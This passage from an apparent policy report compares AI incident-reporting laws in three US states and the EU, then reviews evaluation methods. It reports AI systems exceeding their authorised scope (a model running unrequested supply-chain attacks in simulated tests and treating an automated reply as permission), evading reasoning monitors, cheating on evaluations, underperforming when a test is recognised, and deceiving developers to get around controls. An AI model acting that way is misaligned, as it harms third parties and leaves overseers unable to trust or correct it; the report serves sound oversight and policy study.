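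The clauses on weights and loss of control apply if even one person is injured, and the injury need not be serious. Neither clause covers property damage alone. If an intruder altered a model's weights so that it destroyed $900 million of equipment without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it under either clause. The law does not define "loss of control". Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading" the control of its developer or user, so a developer could argue that a malfunction alone is not a loss of control.

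The catastrophe clause is harder to interpret because the statute doesn't settle whether a developer must report harm below the legal threshold, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The most natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm exceeds that threshold. But if a model helped a group release a pathogen, and doctors contained the outbreak after 12 people fell seriously ill, the harm would fall below the threshold despite coming from the danger the law describes.

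Only the deception clause requires no harm, which makes it the closest thing in the state laws to a rule on near misses. It covers only a model that deceives its developer while trying to get around controls or monitoring, so lying to a customer doesn't count. A coding agent that disguises a failed test has deceived its developer, but the developer could reasonably conclude that this reveals little about catastrophic risk.

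The exception for evaluations protects a common kind of research, in which testers deliberately give a model a reason to deceive them. If companies had to report every deception that such a test elicited, they would have a reason to stop testing. But the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. If a model tampered with its activity logs during a test of its hacking ability, the developer might still have to report it.

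The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly adopted all four clauses in the same words. The laws differ in when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts and who receives the report.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms the Act lists, such as a death or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Act does not define "incident" on its own, as the European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidelines for high-risk systems, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025).

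Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, whether or not they have signed the Code of Practice. The Code, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets fixed reporting deadlines for signatories and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the harms they must report.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
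| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The Code allows more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach. It does not explain why, but one plausible reason is that a cyberattack or a power grid failure can spread to other victims while officials wait for a report.

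A signatory must report if it establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to the harm, even if the model was an indirect cause or one of several. Near misses need no report of their own, but if monitoring has revealed a pattern of near misses connected with a serious incident, the signatory must include that pattern in its report on the incident.

The Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, those providers will normally have 15 days to report, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that develops a frontier model and also sells a high-risk product built on it could have to report under both duties once the high-risk rules apply.

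### When the clock starts

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination that it occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
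| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Updates | Optional | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |

California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. A company that is still investigating could argue that it has only discovered a possible incident. New York nearly adopted the same rule. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul proposed a 15-day deadline and wanted to require a report only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislative leaders secured a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report once the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

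Under the codified text, the New York State Legislature's *Reporting* (2026), the reporting deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred "or" learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. If the earlier event controls, New York's rule is the same as Illinois'. But a developer could argue that it complies by meeting either deadline, and so could wait until its investigation ends. Illinois avoids this problem by naming only reasonable belief.

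Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 engineers find strong evidence in the logs that a model escaped its controls and caused a technician's injury. The company confirms this at 9 a.m. on Friday. In Illinois the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, a day before the confirmation. In New York it is due at the same time on the strict reading, or at 9 a.m. the following Monday on the lenient one. In California it is due by 16 March if finding the logs counts as discovery, or by 20 March if discovery means confirmation.

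All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, and none runs from the event itself. The reasonable-belief test is partly objective, so a company can't delay the deadline by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion. But the deadline doesn't start until the company learns the facts, which happens later if its monitoring is poor.

The 24-hour rule in the state laws applies when a developer learns that a critical safety incident is putting people in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The developer must then alert a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. However, a theft of model weights does not count as a critical safety incident until someone has been killed or injured, so the rule does not require a developer to warn anyone before then, even if it expects the thieves to hurt people the next day. The same is true of a model that has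 escaped control but not yet harmed anyone, unless it deceived its developer in the way the deception clause describes. Other laws may still require a warning in these cases.

### What a report contains

The American reports are short. All three states must provide a form that asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. Illinois law also directly requires developers to report the first three items. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report, but none of the laws requires one. New York's office can make rules requiring such updates, since the statute lets it consider requiring more information after an incident.

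The EU's initial report must cover seven subjects, so far as the company knows them:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model was involved
- the evidence of the model's involvement
- what the company has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also lists a root cause analysis among the required details, though the company can supply it later. The company must eventually describe the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. An authority would need these details to judge whether another company's model has the same weakness.

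Updates continue at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. If a company files its initial report on day 5 and resolves the incident on day 100, it owes updates by days 33, 61 and 89 and a final report by day 160. The company largely decides when the incident is resolved, but declaring this early brings forward the deadline for the final report.

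Signatories must also keep track of relevant information before any incident occurs, and keep their records for at least five years. The Code warns that this information is often scattered, and that companies may lose or overwrite it before they learn of an incident. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission published a template for incident reports on 4 November 2025, which follows the Code's list.

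A detailed report could also help someone sue the company, but under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this principle with the EU's rules on data breaches, under which reporting does not automatically lead to sanctions. It leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. The state laws contain no such assurance, though New York's preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

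### Who can read the reports

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws but let officials share them within government. In California and Illinois, officials may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office may share reports with any other government body and has more freedom in weighing those risks.

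In each state, the Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to file a report, but only Illinois requires developers to send incident reports directly to the Attorney General. The office that receives reports in New York only has to consider passing them on. The EU treats what companies send to the AI Office as confidential.

The public will depend on annual summaries that combine incidents and remove names. California's begin on 1 January 2027 and New York's on 1 January 2028, and Illinois' first is due by 1 January 2029. Officials send the summaries to their state's legislature and governor, and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The laws cover so few developers that one unusual detail could identify a company, so officials may remove much of the detail that others could learn from. In New York and Illinois, they must also include any recommended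 changes to the law.

Developers could eventually report incidents to the federal government instead. Each state can recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, and developers can then comply by following the federal rule. California might then receive no reports, but New York would still require a copy at the same time as the federal filing. Illinois can recognise only a federal regime that also requires independent audits.

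### Stolen weights with nobody hurt

Suppose hackers copy the weights of a company's frontier model on 5 April 2027. The company's security staff discover the theft on 8 April. Nobody has been injured, and the hackers have not yet used the copy.

No American state requires the company to report the theft, because it has not resulted in death or injury, no catastrophic risk has materialised, and the model neither escaped control nor deceived anyone. The company could lose its most valuable asset, and every safeguard that depends on the company running the model, without having to tell California's Office of Emergency Services.

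If the company has signed the EU Code, it must report by 13 April. The Code's definition of exfiltration includes a transfer by an "unauthorised actor", so it covers theft by outsiders as well as a model that copies itself. A developer that has not signed could more easily argue that it need not report, because Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches and a theft would therefore be a serious incident under the Act only if it caused one of the listed harms. Losing the weights might count as serious harm to property, but that is less certain than the Code's explicit rule.

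Suppose that in June someone uses the stolen copy to sabotage a factory, and a worker breaks an arm. The theft has now resulted in bodily injury, so it becomes a critical safety incident two months after it happened. The company must report it in California within 15 days of discovering this, and in New York and Illinois within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it. The company might learn of the injury very late, because it can't monitor a copy on somebody else's computers.

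### An attack on a hospital network

In the other invented case, criminals use a model through an ordinary paid account. They get past its refusals and direct it step by step as it finds a way into a hospital's network and writes software that locks the computers. A patient dies on 4 May 2027 because treatment comes too late. The hospital restores the network after nine days. On 20 May the police tell the developer that the criminals used its model.

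The developer still doesn't have to report this under the state laws. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, and the definition excludes cyberattacks that people direct. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the model did not deceive its developer. It did what its user asked, so this is hard to call a loss of control. Even if other patients are in danger, the 24-hour rule doesn't apply, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

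Under the EU Code, the deadlines run from 20 May, when the developer learns of its model's involvement. The attack is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer must report it by 25 May. It must report the death by 30 May. One report by the earlier date could cover both. If the attack had permanently disabled the hospital's systems, the developer would have only until 22 May. Because the hospital recovered, the disruption was probably serious but not irreversible.

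Giving the model more independence would not change whether the three American states require a report, unless it escaped control. If the criminals had told it to attack the hospital and left it alone, the attack would have lacked meaningful human oversight, but one death would still not make it a catastrophe, and the model would still have followed its user's wishes. If a hospital technician had instead asked it to test the network's defences, and it had ignored orders to stop and caused the same death, all three states would require a report.

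| Event | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights, nobody hurt | No report | No report | 5 days |
| Someone later uses the stolen copy and injures a worker | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for the theft; 15 for the injury, if serious |
| Criminals direct the hospital attack, one death | No report | No report | 5 days for the attack, 10 for the death |
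| Model ignores orders to stop and attacks the hospital, one death | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for the attack, 10 for the death |

A narrow definition has some advantages. A small state office can read a few serious reports carefully, and ordinary cybercrime already has its own authorities. The developer in the hospital case may also have had little to do with the death if the criminals could have used other tools. But the Californian legislature's stated purpose was to let the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. Three of the four clauses apply only after harm has occurred, although a report of a stolen model is most useful before anyone has used it.

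### Voluntary channels

Companies can report more than the law requires. California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models too small to count as frontier models, while New York's law does not mention such incidents. All three states also accept reports from members of the public. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The hospital in the example could therefore itself alert the state, though it would be asked on the form to explain why the attack was a critical safety incident.

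In Europe, signatories of the Code must help users, other companies and outsiders report what they know about incidents by telling them about any direct channels to the developer or the authorities. They must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. This duty to search partly makes up for reporting deadlines that depend on when the company learns of an incident, because a signatory that never looked for outside evidence would breach its commitments.

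Developers can also warn each other through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, model vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Such warnings can help other developers more than a report to a government would, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. If hackers stole one company's weights, the other companies would want to know how they got in. However, sharing is voluntary, and a company may hesitate to tell competitors about an embarrassing failure. Telling them also doesn't fulfil a legal duty to tell the authorities.

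### Whistleblowers

If a developer says nothing, an employee may be the only person able to alert the authorities. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop these employees from disclosing information or retaliate against them for doing so. The protection applies when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety and reporting rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

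Failing to file a required incident report is a violation, so a covered employee can safely disclose it. The company did not have to report the theft of the weights, however, so an employee who disclosed it would need to show reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic danger. Lax security around a model that could help make biological weapons might meet that test.

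California's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" more widely than the state's reporting rules do. Its definition covers foundation models of any size and includes unauthorised access to weights that causes only property damage. The wider definition affects which employees have the special protection, because the term is part of the definition of a covered employee, but it does not require companies to report more incidents.

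Covered employees can report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send the person who raised a concern monthly updates, and share the disclosures every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom the employee accuses.

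The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who was dismissed, for example, must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, to the much higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order temporary protection while the case continues and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. From 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual anonymized summary of whistleblower reports.

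Illinois copies much of this and adds the state's emergency agency to the permitted recipients. Its new law omits California's rules on proof and legal fees, but it amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation in good faith, including a researcher who discovers an unreported incident by chance. The new law also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably apply the exemption as the legislature intended, but an employee who fears exposure might not want to rely on that.

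New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there depend on general employment law. New York shares the fastest reporting deadline with Illinois but offers the least specific protection to someone who reveals that a company missed it.

In the EU, the Code treats whistleblower protection as one sign of a healthy risk culture. Its examples include telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against anyone who reasonably believes that the information they give the authorities about systemic risk is true. That wording covers anyone who worked for the company, which could include contractors whom the American laws leave out. But these are examples of good practice, and legal protection comes from the EU's whistleblower directive and national laws. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting thought those laws left gaps and recommended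 a dedicated AI Office channel that would allow anonymous communication. The Office opened a confidential channel in November 2025.

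## Experiments on whether tests can show that a threshold is crossed

Capability thresholds only work if a developer can tell whether its model has crossed one. A single success can be enough to show that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have been unlucky, poorly equipped or unwilling to try. The developer has to rule out all of these explanations before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

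### How many failures rule out an ability

When a model fails a test, bad luck is the easiest explanation to rule out. If the model has a fixed chance *p* of succeeding at a task and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* straight failures, a tester can reject, at 95% confidence, every value of *p* for which this chance is below 5%.

| Failures in a row, with no success | Highest true success rate still plausible |
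|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A model that fails twenty tests in a row could still have a 14% success rate, which is dangerous if its user can try again. Ten attempts would give that user a 78% chance of at least one success. Ruling out a success rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on 1 December 2026 that illustrate both kinds of inference. Its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that it completed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, this implies a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. The older GPT-5.6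 Sol failed every time, but if it also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%.

A frontier developer can afford to repeat automated tests like this hundreds of times. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for a GPT-6.2 Astra run. At those rates, 299 runs would cost about $50,000 and take 19 days if ten ran at once.

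The calculation is invalid if the attempts fail for a shared reason, such as a bug in the model's tools or too small a compute budget. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computation changes how capable an agent appears. A run of 299 failures on a small compute budget is therefore weak evidence that an attacker with a large one would fail.

Successes can also mislead. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached its answer before counting it as a success. In Zero Energy, a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation.

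The Zero Energy results support OpenAI's decision three months earlier to place GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level, which concerns hardened targets, but they are not conclusive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

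The lower thresholds for biological weapons concern how much a model helps someone with basic training, so the most direct test is to put novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this kind with 153 people, most of them undergraduates.

The researchers gave 77 participants access to the internet and to frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave another 76 access only to the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous help.

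The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to models multiplying them by about two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they estimated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, raising that chance to 80% would take four times as many participants, or about 320 in each group.

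Several of the other results favour the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model users succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it does make a very large effect from these models unlikely.

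The trial also casts doubt on the common practice of using a model's scores on written tests to infer how much it would help novices. Frontier models already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, yet participants struggled to get correct answers from them for one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Unlike experts, novices often can't recognise a wrong answer or ask a better question.

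Participants used models from mid-2025, with GPT-5 arriving only in the last weeks of the study, so the result gives no reassurance about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

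Timing also makes it hard to base a release decision on such a trial. The laboratory work alone took twice the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests for testing, and the results appeared six months after that work ended.

### Deciding in advance what counts as uplift

A developer that sees its results before deciding how much help is "meaningful" can choose a definition that suits it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the developer specify before the test who counts as a non-expert, which attacks are in scope and how large an improvement must be to count as meaningful. The framework, developed at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

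The researchers tried this on an unreleased model. They asked 527 participants to write attack plans for fictional scenarios. Some had only internet search, and some had the model from the start. Others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

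For uplift to count as material, the model had to improve at least one measure by 10% or more of its scale, such as 10 percentage points on a 0 to 100% scale for likelihood of success. The improvement also had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and appear in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

The experts nevertheless rated some of the model's instructions as expert-level in every field, including in 69% of cases for chemical weapons and 19% for biological ones. A developer that relied on expert grading of answers, as many do, would have seen a warning in all four fields but learned little about where the model improved people's plans.

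The strict standard reduces false alarms but makes real uplift easier to miss. If each of the two comparisons has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on a given measure, and the comparisons are independent, both will detect it only 64% of the time. In a safety test, a missed effect is usually worse than a false alarm, so a result below the threshold should not count as proof that the model is harmless.

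Amazon added training and filters to address the radiological result, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when retested. This is a useful example of a test changing a product before release, although Amazon both helped write the standard and applied it.

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' estimates of what would have happened. The laboratory trial suggests that such estimates can be far off, because its organisers had also consulted experts and the practical work still proved far harder than they expected.

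### Tests that become too easy

METR's best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an even chance of completing tasks that would take a human expert four hours. By September 2026 the best models could complete nearly all the long tasks in METR's collection. Ballerano (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* that the tests therefore gave no reliable figure above 16 hours. They might not have distinguished a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 200-hour horizon.

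METR published an update on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new collection includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and says that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 40-hour horizon would reach 160 hours in just over seven months, so METR will have to keep adding longer tasks.

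The exact figures are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a horizon estimated at 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

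An extra hour also means different things at different points on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This evidence would make a threshold set at a particular number of hours hard to defend.

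Thresholds for AI research are also hard to test because much of a researcher's work has no answer that a computer can check. METR's update included some such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. A long time horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model could replace a company's research staff, which is one of Anthropic's tests for its AI research threshold.

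Some cyber tests have also become too easy to show the upper limit of a model's ability. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models now solve it every time, so it can show only a minimum level of ability. The security firm Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model improved substantially on the firm's easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the "Elite" category. The Elite challenges can still help in looking for an upper limit, as long as testers account for the number of attempts.

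### Models that recognise a test

A model may also fail a test because it recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, or appear safe because it behaves better when it detects signs that it is being observed. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. Running more tests doesn't help, because a model that recognises one test in a series will probably recognise the others.

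Frontier models are considerably better than chance at telling tests from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked them which were which. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

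These scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted or whether doing so changes their behavior. Researchers have found some evidence that it does and some that it doesn't.

In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research published work on training models not to act covertly. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that, in the same research, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. But it also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which similar changes had at most small effects on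 the answers of open-weight models.

Newer tests with simulated robots suggest that models act more safely when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), models received hazardous tasks, either as a single request or while controlling a simulated robot step by step. Their visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of the single requests and 6% of the robot episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. This is only a correlation, because an obviously dangerous request may make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse, without the suspicion causing the refusal.

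Counting remarks that express suspicion also misses any suspicion a model doesn't state. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports such remarks in about 9% of transcripts in one evaluation, a figure best read as a minimum. Written reasoning may become less useful for detecting suspicion, because OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its reasoning monitors when testers told them to.

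*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, because the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested (evaluation awareness). This was more honest than publishing a good score with a caveat, but it left the developer without the outside evidence it had asked for.

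### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a result can depend on the situation testers choose. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises with a defined target. In each simulation, earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra's tools returned, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks.

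Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a test of whether Astra would attack open-source software outside an exercise in order to complete the exercise. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but it faced a smaller set of scenarios. Some runs ended before the model had finished, so longer tests might have produced higher rates.

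Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks but did not eliminate them. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs under the standard instructions. When AISI added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, Astra attacked in 4 of 49 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 20%.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Part of the measured rate may therefore be due to the automated reply, a standard feature of automated tests, but companies also run agents with nobody there to answer.

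AISI designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, which is another reason not to treat the 29.2% as a rate for ordinary use. Souly and colleagues also think some of the attacks may have happened because Astra noticed that its surroundings were simulated. A model that believes it is in a simulation may take more risks, so evaluation awareness can make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is.

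OpenAI's own test ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's figures, which show that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of results could be correct, since Astra may respect limits in the situations OpenAI tested and ignore them in the harder ones that AISI devised. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. A rate of 0% in OpenAI's test did not rule out the behaviour in AISI's, and repeating OpenAI's test any number of times would not have revealed it.

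The problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a follow-up by AISI, found that most of the models tested sometimes carried out such attacks in simulation, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Developers partly avoid these difficulties through precautionary classification, treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold whenever tests cannot rule that out. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic follows the same logic in treating Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model.

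The main advantage is that a developer can act without first recording 299 failed attempts or running a trial with 640 people. Uncertainty then leads to more protection, and the company gains nothing from a careless test, provided it admits how little the test could rule out. This matters more as testing gets harder. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release because models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

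Legitimate users bear some of the burden, as biologists did when Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 blocked harmless requests. The classification also becomes less informative. When Anthropic places a model at CB-1, outsiders learn only that the company has not ruled out the danger. If every new flagship model receives the same label, no one can use it to tell which models are more dangerous.

Precautions also become more expensive at higher thresholds. If a company sees a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, a safeguard is worth having when the harm it would prevent is more than ten times its cost. Filters on a narrow range of biology questions easily meet that condition if they might prevent an epidemic. Holding back a flagship model for months costs far more, so the company has a stronger incentive to conclude that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was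 below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, where a mistake would be more serious than at CB-1.

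## How developers' frameworks and conduct have scored

Tests seldom settle whether a model is dangerous, so a lot depends on what its developer has promised to do when the evidence is unclear. Several groups have graded these promises, and some have also graded the companies' conduct. When few companies had a framework, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, with 21 indicators and grades from A to F. They gave only sample grades and left the actual grading to others.

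### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published under the Seoul commitments. Their 65 criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight:

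- Risk identification: how the company looks for dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurable thresholds follow from that.
- Risk treatment: its safeguards, and how it checks that they still work.
- Risk governance: who decides, and who can challenge the decision.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. It therefore scored only 10% on the criterion of expressing risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability.

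| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
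| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Best parts combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

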